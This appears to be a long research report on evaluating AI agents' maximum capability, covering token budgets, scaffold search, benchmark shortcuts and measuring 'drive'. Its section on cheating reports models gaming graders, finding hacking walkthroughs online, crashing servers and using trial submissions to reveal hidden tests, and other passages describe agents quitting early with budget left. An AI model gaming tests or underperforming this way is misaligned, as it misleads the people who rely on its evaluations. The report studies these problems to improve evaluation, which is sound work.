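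| Benchmark | Usual budget, at most | Largest budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
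| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench looks almost flat in the fourth column only because its usual budget was already close to the largest one tested. Its scores rose nearly as fast per tenfold increase in budget as those on FrontierMath. HealthBench scores did level off early. All six models had stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget more than 600-fold from there added 0.3 points.

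Whether newer models gain more also depends on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score rose once the model began solving tasks. The rank correlation between this rate and the model's release date was 0.94 on the narrow cyber tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-bench Pro, and close to zero on the other two. The cyber correlation is based on ten models, and each of the others is based on six.

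### Reading a flat curve

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as levelled off when its growth over the last doubling of the budget falls below 1 point per tenfold increase. In symbols, if y is the score in percentage points and T the largest budget, the growth rate is

g = [y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the rule amounts to a gain of less than 0.3 points in the last doubling. Few benchmarks are large enough to measure a gain that small. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, each model made 60 runs with feedback and 60 without. If one of 60 runs first succeeds in the second half of its budget, the score rises by 1.7 points, which puts the curve above the threshold. The curve therefore counts as levelled off only if none of the 60 runs first succeeds that late. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true gain of up to about 5 points.

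Token cut-offs can also flatten a curve, and they affect the longest tasks first. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed. This minimum rose with the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens. A benchmark with only one-hour and 20-hour tasks would have a flat curve between the budgets needed for each, even for a model able to do both.

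Limits on time or steps have the same effect, and a plot of score against tokens doesn't show them. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit layout design, one agent ran into the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Giving the slower agent more tokens might not have raised its score, because it would still have run out of time. An evaluator can check for this by counting the failed runs in which the agent was still working when it hit a limit.

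A run may also end long before it uses up its budget. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the model received no feedback, this rule ended every run on HealthBench and 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam, so most of the flat part of those curves covers budgets that the agents never used. The flat part shows that the models ran out of new answers within a single run, but it doesn't establish that they reached their maximum.

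On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens when they had no feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same token budget among ten separate runs and counted a question as solved if any run got it right, the average score rose from 42% to 61%. The language model that graded the answers accepted only about 1 in 2,000 wrong ones, so grading errors explain little of the increase.

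On HealthBench, ten runs raised the share of conversations that scored above a set mark from 50% to 78%, but this gain is harder to trust. The grades often differed from those of stronger graders, with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. Part of the increase is probably selection inflation, because pass@10 uses the best of ten grades, and the best grade is more likely to be one that was too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, which would be true if pass@10 averaged the grades.

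New methods can also restart growth, as they did in the seventh round of the Meta-Harness search and when a new scaffold took GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71% on software flaws. No one could have predicted that jump from a plot of the old scaffold's results. A flat curve shows only that more of one kind of effort has stopped raising the score while the other kinds are held fixed. An evaluator can test whether the score will rise again by changing one of the other kinds, for example by switching to a scaffold with a different design or dividing the tokens among several runs.

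*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a curve also stays flat if the tasks are so easy that extra computation can't help, or so hard that the model almost never succeeds. Both may have happened on The Last Ones, where the newest model tested, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, levelled off near the maximum of 32 steps, and the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, after only a few.

### Curves that keep rising

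The best measured score can keep rising after the best true score has levelled off. If an evaluator has tried 50 equally good configurations on 100 tasks, trying 50 more such configurations will raise the best measured score by about 1.3 points through selection inflation alone. Scoring the leading configuration on held-out tasks at each stage removes this rise.

Some scales also hide a levelling-off. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that their solutions kept improving. It rates solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times for every loss. If the same agent makes two sets of independent attempts, one ten times as large as the other, the best attempt in the larger set will also win ten times for every loss to the best in the smaller set. Restarting from scratch therefore adds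 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, however small the real differences in quality become. A rising Elo curve shows that larger budgets usually produce better solutions, but not how much better they are.

The agents' gains per tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then declined. Once that gain falls below 400 points, an evaluator gets more from using the remaining tokens to start new runs than from continuing the current one.

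### Choosing a budget and predicting beyond it

AISI is working on finding "minimum informative budgets" by raising the token budget until a model's reach, the range of tasks it can solve, stops growing. At smaller budgets, a failure may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two of a model's runs solve it, so that one lucky run doesn't extend the budget. The resulting budget applies only to the model and tasks used to find it. Newer models often continue to improve at budgets where older ones stopped, so a budget that was informative for one model may be too small for its successor.

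Irregular's measure, cost per success, shows how efficiently an agent uses its budget. It is the number of tokens used across all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget where it is lowest, but that is too early to stop when estimating a maximum. Suppose 100 attempts use 400 million tokens and succeed 20 times at a small budget, and use 3 billion tokens and succeed 40 times at a large one. The cost per success rises from 20 million tokens to 75 million, so this method would select the small budget even though the agent succeeds twice as often with the large one.

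When running an agent until its score levels off is too expensive, an evaluator can fit a curve to runs with smaller budgets and extend it. The simplest choice is a straight line against the logarithm of tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found this pattern in two simulated attacks, with no levelling-off for models released up to February 2026. One explanation, which fits AISI's finding about task length, is that the tasks' token requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the budget brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. Extending the line assumes that the harder tasks are spread the same way, that the model can do them at all, and that the scaffold still works in runs many times longer. The line must also bend before it reaches 100%, as it did for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

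If a curve levels off, the evaluator could report its limit as the ceiling, but small errors in the scores can change the estimated limit a lot. Suppose an agent scores 20% with 1 million tokens, 30% with 10 million and 35% with 100 million. The gains are 10 points and then 5, and if each further gain is half the one before, the score approaches 40%. If the last score were 37% instead, each gain would be 0.7 times the one before and the limit would be about 53%. With a last score of 33%, the limit would be about 34%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, chance alone could easily shift a score by 2 points. AISI lists predicting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is still developing methods for it.

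## Whether the gain comes from the model or from the scaffold

Suppose a search raises an agent's score from 40% to 60%, and the gain persists on held-out tasks. The new scaffold may bring out more of the model's ability, but it may also give the model extra attempts, supply knowledge the model lacks, or exploit a flaw in the test. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time: allowing both scaffolds many attempts, giving the old scaffold as much computation as the new one, disabling suspicious parts of the new scaffold, or changing how the test presents its tasks.

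### Solving new tasks, or the same tasks more often

A scaffold can raise pass@1 without adding to the tasks a model can solve. If the success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, pass@1 rises by 40 points, but with 64 attempts the agent would almost certainly solve the task at either rate. Kim and colleagues call this elicitation, a narrower use of the word than usual. They call it expansion when an agent solves tasks it never solved before. To separate the two, they compared pass@k in the starting scaffold with pass@k in scaffolds found by Meta-Harness, the search over scaffold code. As a stronger reference, they also ran either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning effort in the starting scaffold.

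On LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a case, the search raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 from 18.9% to 44.0%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 28.0% in the starting scaffold, 16 points lower. With 11 or more attempts per case, however, the larger model solved more cases, reaching 60% at 64 attempts. The smaller model solved 56% at 64 attempts after the search, up from 53% in its starting scaffold. Of the 25.1 points it gained at pass@1, 21.0 came from cases that it solved at least once in both scaffolds.

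The larger model's lead at pass@64 is only four of the test's 100 cases. The starting scaffold may also have benefited from drawing new worked examples for every attempt, since variety between attempts raises pass@64. But when Kim and colleagues ran the search three times, the smaller model's average over LawBench and two other text tasks fell behind at 64 attempts every time.

A scaffold can also give the model access to new information. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from more than one encyclopedia page, and the scaffold searches for pages twice. The starting scaffold repeated the original question as its second search. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, it never reached the page it needed in 128 runs. The optimised scaffold based its second search on the results of the first, reached the page in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. More attempts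 with the starting scaffold would probably not have closed that gap.

The gains were smaller on hard tasks. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 71% of the hard HotpotQA questions in its starting scaffold and 71 to 73% in the selected ones, while the larger reference model, Qwen3-32B, solved 78%. These percentages would fit a set of 41 questions, of which the larger model would have solved two or three more. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more hard questions, pass@1 rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but pass@128 stayed at 73%. On the hard tasks of AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, the selected scaffolds raised pass@128 from 83% to between 89% and 92%, and the reference, the same model with high reasoning effort, reached 92%. No selected scaffold beat its reference on hard tasks at any number of attempts, though one AppWorld scaffold tied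 at 128.

Some gains from a scaffold come only from changing the format of the model's answers. When the grader required an exact match, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA because it often put the right answer in a full sentence. When Kim and colleagues switched to a grader that accepts such sentences, Qwen3-32B scored higher. Under the first grader, a scaffold could have raised Qwen3-32B's score by telling it to answer in a few words.

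### Running the agent more often instead

A scaffold search runs the agent many times, and the same number of runs in the starting scaffold might do just as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method got five runs per task. In one condition the agent could use the benchmark's tests to check its work and choose among its attempts, and in the other it had to judge for itself. The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

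| Method | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One run in the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate runs | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five runs, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Five versions of one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Five versions of a scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The second column gives pass@5 for the methods with five runs. By that measure, improving one scaffold for all tasks did slightly worse than repeating the starting scaffold. A single run solved 67.6% of tasks in the starting scaffold and 69.7% in the improved one, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from having five attempts. Wang and colleagues also searched for a scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best one on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. Its average score there was the same as the starting scaffold's.

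This search tried only five scaffolds, compared with about 60 in a typical Meta-Harness search, and with 34 test tasks it could easily have missed a true gain of a few points. Retrying also requires five runs for every new task and a way to recognise success, whereas an evaluator runs a search once and can then reuse the scaffold.

Scaffold changes did much better on long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar visual game by playing it, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a human. Wang and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 across 25 games when it could only revise its play, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its scaffold. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 21.1 and 38.2. The models wrote tools for jobs such as comparing successive frames of the game. Both conditions allowed the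 same number of actions, so extra attempts don't explain the difference.

Scaffolds can also differ in how much time they need. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 cut its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Giving each task more time closed the gap, so the drop came mostly from Terminus-2 running out of time.

A search may add computation unintentionally. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, tested 16 sets of written instructions that automated searches had produced for agents. On new tasks, agents with these instructions had a success rate 0.1 points higher than agents with the original instructions, but read about 16% more text. About half of the added rules required the agent to recheck its work. Gains were larger on the tasks used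 in the searches, but Zhou and colleagues showed that selection inflation alone could have produced gains of that size.

### Dividing a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, estimate how much each source contributes to a gain. Let S₀ be the score in the starting scaffold and S₁ the score in the new one. The evaluator measures two more scores. S₀⁺ is the score in the starting scaffold when it gets as much computation as the new one uses, for example through repeated runs and a majority vote. S₁⁻ is the score in the new scaffold after the evaluator disables every part that exploits a peculiarity of the benchmark. The gain then splits into

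S₁ − S₀ = [S₁ − S₁⁻] + [S₀⁺ − S₀] + [S₁⁻ − S₀⁺]

The first bracket measures overfitting, the second measures extra computation, and the third measures whatever remains. An AI agent finds the suspicious parts and proposes how to match the computation, and a person checks both.

In one case, the search helped the small model Qwen3-4B solve 13 more of 48 SWE-bench tasks, a gain of 27.1 points. The new scaffold warned the model whenever its code change exceeded a certain size, because successful changes in the search tasks had been small. Disabling that rule removed 3 of the 13 added tasks. The new scaffold also made 44% more model calls, and giving the starting scaffold the same number of calls recovered another 3. The remaining 7 came from changes that would help on almost any coding task, such as telling the model when an edit had not altered any file.

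Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search program, of which 21 showed a significant gain. Overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average, extra computation for 14% and the remainder for 32%. The shares depend heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Cases | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
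| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many varied associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The most extreme case comes from ALFWorld, where an agent might have to heat some food and put it on a table. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote scaffolds for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and raised the success rate on the games used in the search from 0% to 100%. The winning scaffold was a 503-line program that never called the small model. It relied on a list of where household objects usually are and a recipe for each kind of chore.

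A held-out test did not reveal the problem, because the program also succeeded in 93.3% of 120 new games. Some of these games took place in a room that the search games had not included, or involved new kinds of chore, such as cooling an object, but the program already contained a procedure for cooling. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus knew ALFWorld, a well-known benchmark, from its training. The score therefore measures that knowledge and does not depend on the small model's ability.

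The audit may miss some shortcuts, so the overfitting figure is a minimum and the remainder is a maximum. The remainder can also include selection inflation, because Ding and colleagues divide the gain on the search tasks. Two of the SWE-bench scaffolds whose entire gain fell in the remainder did worse than the starting scaffold on held-out tasks.

### Shortcuts that survive held-out tasks

Held-out tasks can reveal when the lessons in a prompt apply only to the tasks used in the search. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) is a comparison by a company that was testing its own search method. It found that GEPA had expanded a 5-line prompt into 103 lines of lessons about individual tasks, and the pass rate on the search tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. After the researchers added new tasks, the agent scored 54.5% with the expanded prompt and 56.8% with the original.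 The earlier gain had disappeared, though the difference between these two scores is small enough to be chance.

A pattern that runs through the whole benchmark is harder to detect. In 21 of the 35 LiveMath questions that Ding and colleagues used for the search, one option stated that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was always right, both in these questions and in the held-out ones. A scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B picked it whenever it appeared, and so answered all 53 held-out questions with the option correctly, compared with 22 of the 71 without it.

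Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, look for such patterns by changing the benchmark's format while keeping its questions, answers and documents the same. They compare the new scaffold's lead over the starting scaffold before and after the change. Comparing leads is better than comparing scores because a new format may make the test harder for both scaffolds.

One of their searches used questions about US Treasury documents, in which the unit for a table nearly always appears just above it. The new scaffold led the starting one by 8.2 points on the questions used in the search. After the researchers changed how search results presented the text around tables, the new scaffold trailed by 5.1 points. On an artificial benchmark with planted shortcuts, removing the shortcuts cut another scaffold's gain from 11.7 points to 3.0. The starting scaffold's score fell from 82% to 15%,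 so the agent had depended heavily on the shortcuts even before the search began.

The evidence from software repair is weaker. On 21 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a change in format reduced a scaffold's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8. With five runs per task, the scaffold's lead fell from nine successes to four out of 105, and a drop that small could be chance. *Bad Genius* also presents a search method that requires scaffolds to keep their gains under each damaging change it discovers. The scaffold from this search kept 10.5 of its 11.4 points on the same tasks, but the comparison favours it because the search had already used this format change.

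A scaffold whose gain depends on document format still helps people whose documents have that format. It may be useless for other formats, so the evaluator needs to know which formats the claim covers.

### Cheating as a source of false maxima

Agents can also get points without doing the intended work. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, distinguishes solution contamination, where a model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. In CAISI's tests, models searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges, and crashed servers instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

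Searching for the best score makes this problem worse because it favours configurations in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks honestly in configuration A. In configuration B it solves 40% honestly and cheats successfully on half of the rest, for a measured score of 70%. The search will select B, which will also score 70% on held-out tasks with the same flaws. If the evaluator discovers the cheating only afterwards and counts it as failure, B's score drops to 40%, and the evaluator has missed A's 50%. The evaluator therefore has to check for cheating during the search as well as at the end.

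The possible error is very large. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a program that looks for flaws in benchmarks. The program reached near-perfect scores on 9 of 10 popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Cheating also made a capability estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost uninterpretable. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model sometimes used trial submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate is 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports an estimate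 of about 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so the higher figure is a long extrapolation.

Neither rule shows what the model would have scored if it had been unable to cheat, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. If the reviewers caught every case of cheating, that score is between the two figures or equal to one of them. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would narrow the range. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer doing this. All four of its agent benchmarks let models find answers, either in the stored history of a software project or on the web. The developer removed the stored history before testing its models, then checked the runs for cheating and found no significant amount.

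Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, counts a run as cheating only if the agent carried out an exploit and its commands show that purpose, for example by editing the program that collects the scores. The reviewers don't require the model to have stated its intention, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. Agents may use public methods and code. Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard has a stricter rule for the web. Under its *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, a run scores zero if the agent finds the solution online, and teams have to submit a full record of every successful run.

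### What a capability claim should cover

One position is that a capability claim should cover whatever people could do with the model, including with scaffolds they build around it. METR and Google DeepMind come close to this when they set the limit at plausible improvements or at the effort a motivated bad actor would make. On this view, extra attempts count if users can afford them and can recognise a success. Knowledge written into the scaffold also counts, because users could write it in themselves. Points gained from a flaw in the test don't count, because the flaw won't be there in real use.

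The other position is that the claim should cover only what the model contributes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues explain that this requires testing every model with the same scaffold, tools and budget. Such a test shows whether one model is better than another, or whether a new version has improved, but only with that scaffold, which may suit some models better than others. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare testing models this way to running a racing engine on a test bench, and testing complete agents to timing the whole car on a track. They recommend separate rankings for models and complete agents because a higher agent score doesn't prove that the model is better.

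The ALFWorld program shows why evaluators need to keep the two questions apart. Anyone with the program can complete 93% of the games, so the score is relevant to what users can do. But the score isn't evidence that Qwen3.5-0.8B is capable, because users don't need that model to get the same result. To measure what access to a model adds, an evaluator can run the same scaffold with a weaker model, or with none, and see how far the score falls. This test would also be useful for the scaffolds that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, one of which answered every question in code.

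A scaffold's tools are evidence of a model's ability if the model wrote them itself, as the models did while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. A comparison that uses a reference scaffold would include that ability only if the scaffold let every model write its own tools.

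## Searching for the prompt that brings out the most drive

An evaluator can also search for the prompt that makes a model try hardest. A new prompt may raise the score by making the task easier for the model without making it work any harder, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the search has worked. To measure drive, the evaluator has to compare what the agent achieved with what it could have achieved by using all of its abilities.

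### Drive as a share of full use

Everitt and colleagues place the agent's score on a scale between two reference points. The lower point is the score from choosing actions at random, and the upper point is the score the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities:

drive = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

Each score is an average over many runs. A drive of 1 means that the agent used its full abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A value above 1 means that the evaluator underestimated the agent's abilities. A weak agent that does its best has a drive of 1 even if it does the task badly, because drive is measured relative to what that agent can do.

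Nobody can observe the full-use score directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it. They split the task into subtasks, test the model on each one separately, and calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it did in isolation.

In the block-measuring task, the agent has three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It doesn't know the heights, but it can measure the blocks as often as it likes. Each measurement returns the true height plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. The subtask is to report the height of a single block, and the researchers record how far off the agent's answer is.

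To simulate full use, they take the blocks from an actual run and add to each true height an error drawn from the subtask results. They pick the two blocks that now look tallest and record the true height of that tower. They repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. For the random score, they stack two blocks chosen at random.

With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average, and a tower of the two tallest is 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 17 cm. If it measured the blocks perfectly in the subtask, its drive is (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15), or 0.8. If its measuring errors mean that full use of its ability would give only 17.2 cm, its drive is (17 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.91. So the same average height gives a higher drive score to the less capable model.

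Three other tasks test thinking and persistence. In the first, the agent knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. In the second, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task is the same as the second, except that the agent doesn't know the heights.

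### What the block tasks showed

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out models trained to reason at length because these often made up the environment's replies, so the results describe an older kind of model.

Most of the models fell short of full drive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the two tasks that involve measuring could be due to chance. Every model tended to measure too little during a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower using only those readings.

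More capable models didn't always show more drive. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower they had been told to build, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their drive was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that drive is partly a stable property of a model, although all the evidence comes from one simulated world of blocks.

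A model might also do worse on the whole task because the record of its earlier steps grows long and confusing. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the work themselves, so the long record doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

In a small test with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the tower task, Everitt and colleagues added either an instruction to "really go for it" or a statement that the answer didn't matter. The instruction raised performance and the statement lowered it, most clearly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below its estimated full-use score. The test tried only one motivating prompt, so a search over many might have closed more of the gap.

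The estimates of drive are probably too high, at least on the tower task. The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the subtasks, which is plausible because they are short. But the researchers use the number of measurements in the single-block subtask as a separate indicator of drive, and models differed on this measure. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three measurements. For an 8 cm block, averaging three measurements leaves a standard error of 0.46 cm, while averaging 16 would have reduced it to 0.2 cm. A model that stops early on the subtask gets a full-use score below what it could achieve, which makes its drive look higher.

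### Low effort or a wrong picture of the task

An agent that is trying hard can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish this kind of failure from a lack of drive by looking inside the model. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B received a maze as text and moved towards a goal one square at a time. It made the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest mazes, which were 7 squares wide, and 79% of the time on the largest, which were 15 squares wide.

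The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. The share ranged from 37% in the mazes with the most walls to 88% in those with few. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

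That share is hard to interpret, because many wrong moves would fit even a meaningless map by chance. In an open grid with the agent and the goal placed at random, a given direction leads towards the goal 43 to 47% of the time. Some errors in the reconstructed maps may also come from the second network rather than from GPT-OSS-20B. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one.

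Another experiment shows what a lapse in drive might look like. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in a maze that had no door to unlock. The agent still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its few wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

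Prompt search could improve the score in either experiment. A clearer description of the maze would help the model read it, whereas a reminder that the key is useless would remove a distraction. Only the reminder would bring the agent's behaviour closer to its assigned goal without improving how well it reads the maze. To tell these effects apart, the evaluator has to test map reading separately under each prompt.

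### What prompt search does to the ratio

A better prompt can change both the actual score and the full-use score in the formula for drive. Suppose random choice scores 10, the agent scores 15 and the subtasks imply a full-use score of 20, so drive is 0.5. A search then finds a prompt that raises the actual score to 18. Drive rises to 0.8 if the full-use score stays at 20, but the prompt may also help on the subtasks and raise the full-use estimate to 22, which would make drive about 0.67.

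| Where the evaluator uses the better prompts | Actual score | Full-use score | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Whole task only | 18 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Whole task and subtasks | 18 | 22 | 0.67 |
| Subtasks only | 15 | 22 | 0.42 |

The same model can appear to have a drive of anywhere from 0.42 to 0.80, depending on where the evaluator searched, so the whole task and the subtasks need equal search effort. Everitt and colleagues revised their prompts for both by hand but didn't search systematically for the best ones. For some tasks, they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best.

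Equal search effort is difficult to define because a run of the whole task uses far more tokens than a run of a subtask. If both searches used the same number of tokens, the subtask search could try many more prompts. Trying the same number of prompts in each search comes closer to the equal effort the ratio requires, although the choice of prompt may not matter equally for the whole task and the subtasks.

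The evaluator should search for the highest score on the whole task, search separately for the best results on the subtasks, and then calculate the drive ratio. Searching directly for the prompt with the highest ratio would be a mistake, because a confusing prompt might lower the full-use score from 20 to 16 while the actual score stays at 15. Drive would then rise from 0.5 to 0.83 without any improvement in what the agent does.

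Selection inflation, the upward bias from picking the highest of several noisy scores, affects both searches. If 20 prompts were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1 point, this bias would raise the estimate of drive in the example from 0.5 to 0.69 on average. The evaluator can avoid it by scoring the chosen prompt on fresh runs.

### Using more of the budget and using it better

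In experiments from June 2026, researchers tried to get more effort out of Claude Opus 4.6 on a long task. Opus had to learn the taste of a hidden judge, another copy of Opus with its own preferences. It wrote a prompt for a smaller model that composes poems, asked the judge to score some of the poems, and revised the prompt. The experiments used five judges with different tastes, and each run could use up to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 scores.

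The researchers tracked how much of the budget the agent used and how much it improved per score spent. Left to itself, Opus used more scores when given a larger budget, but a smaller share of that budget. It often stopped when it had scores left and better results were still possible.

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. The first was a statement that the judge's taste could be learned, that near-perfect results were possible, and that an average of 4 was far below the best, about 9. The second was general advice, such as testing very different ideas and running controlled comparisons. The first made a large difference. When GPT-5.5 replaced Opus with a budget of 1,000, adding only that statement raised the final result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' normalised scale.

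With both additions, Opus didn't use more of the judge's scores. At the largest budget, it used slightly fewer but learned more from each one, and it wrote and read about 1.3 times as many tokens. A long instruction to try really hard that explained what this meant did not improve the results.

Changes to the scaffold had very different effects. One scaffold saved each submission and included an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with the largest budget, Opus said it had run out of ideas or found the best solution, and stopped asking for scores. On average, more than half the budget was left. Another scaffold included a notice that the final evaluation would begin only after Opus had used 95% of the budget. Opus then used up the remaining scores by retesting old prompts in large batches, and learned little from the results.

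Two other scaffolds worked much better. Whenever the agent submitted, one scaffold replaced it with a fresh copy that received a summary and all the earlier files. The other condensed the record of earlier steps every 40,000 tokens. Combined with the additions to the prompt, the first scaffold roughly doubled the final score at every budget. Both scaffolds also helped at a budget of 1,000 scores, nearly all of which Opus already used without them. At that budget, the agent used about 2.4 times as many tokens to study the same amount of feedback.

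The researchers tried several methods on the same five judges, so selection inflation probably accounts for part of the best result, but it is unlikely to explain a doubling that appeared at every budget. Some of the gain may also have come from something other than drive. The most effective addition to the prompt told the agent how high the scores could go, which an ordinary user wouldn't know. An agent that stops at 4 because it lacks this information may still have plenty of drive. A fresh copy may do better because a long record makes the model reason less clearly. The experiments didn't test for these effects separately, so they can't show how much of the gain came from drive.

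### Appeals to effort

Other experiments have tested prompts that appeal directly to effort. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, added ten short statements to about 1,300 tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion. Some offered a reward, threatened a loss or appealed to a sense of purpose, and others described the task as pointless or hopeless. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had a language model grade the answers for quality and effort.

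The discouraging statements reliably lowered the effort, quality and length of the models' answers. The encouraging ones raised the models' own ratings of their motivation, but their effect on the work depended on the model and the wording. Any improvement was usually larger in effort than in overall quality. The threat of losing money made all the models' answers longer.

A prompt that lowers effort therefore seems easier to find than one that raises it, at least in tasks that require a single answer. This may be partly because the discouraging statements were close to instructions, since one of them told the model that there was no point in trying hard. A model giving a single answer also has little chance to persist. An agent on a long task can stop early, so a prompt can have more effect on how much work it does. The grades for effort are weak evidence in either direction, because a language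 model may assume that a longer answer took more effort.

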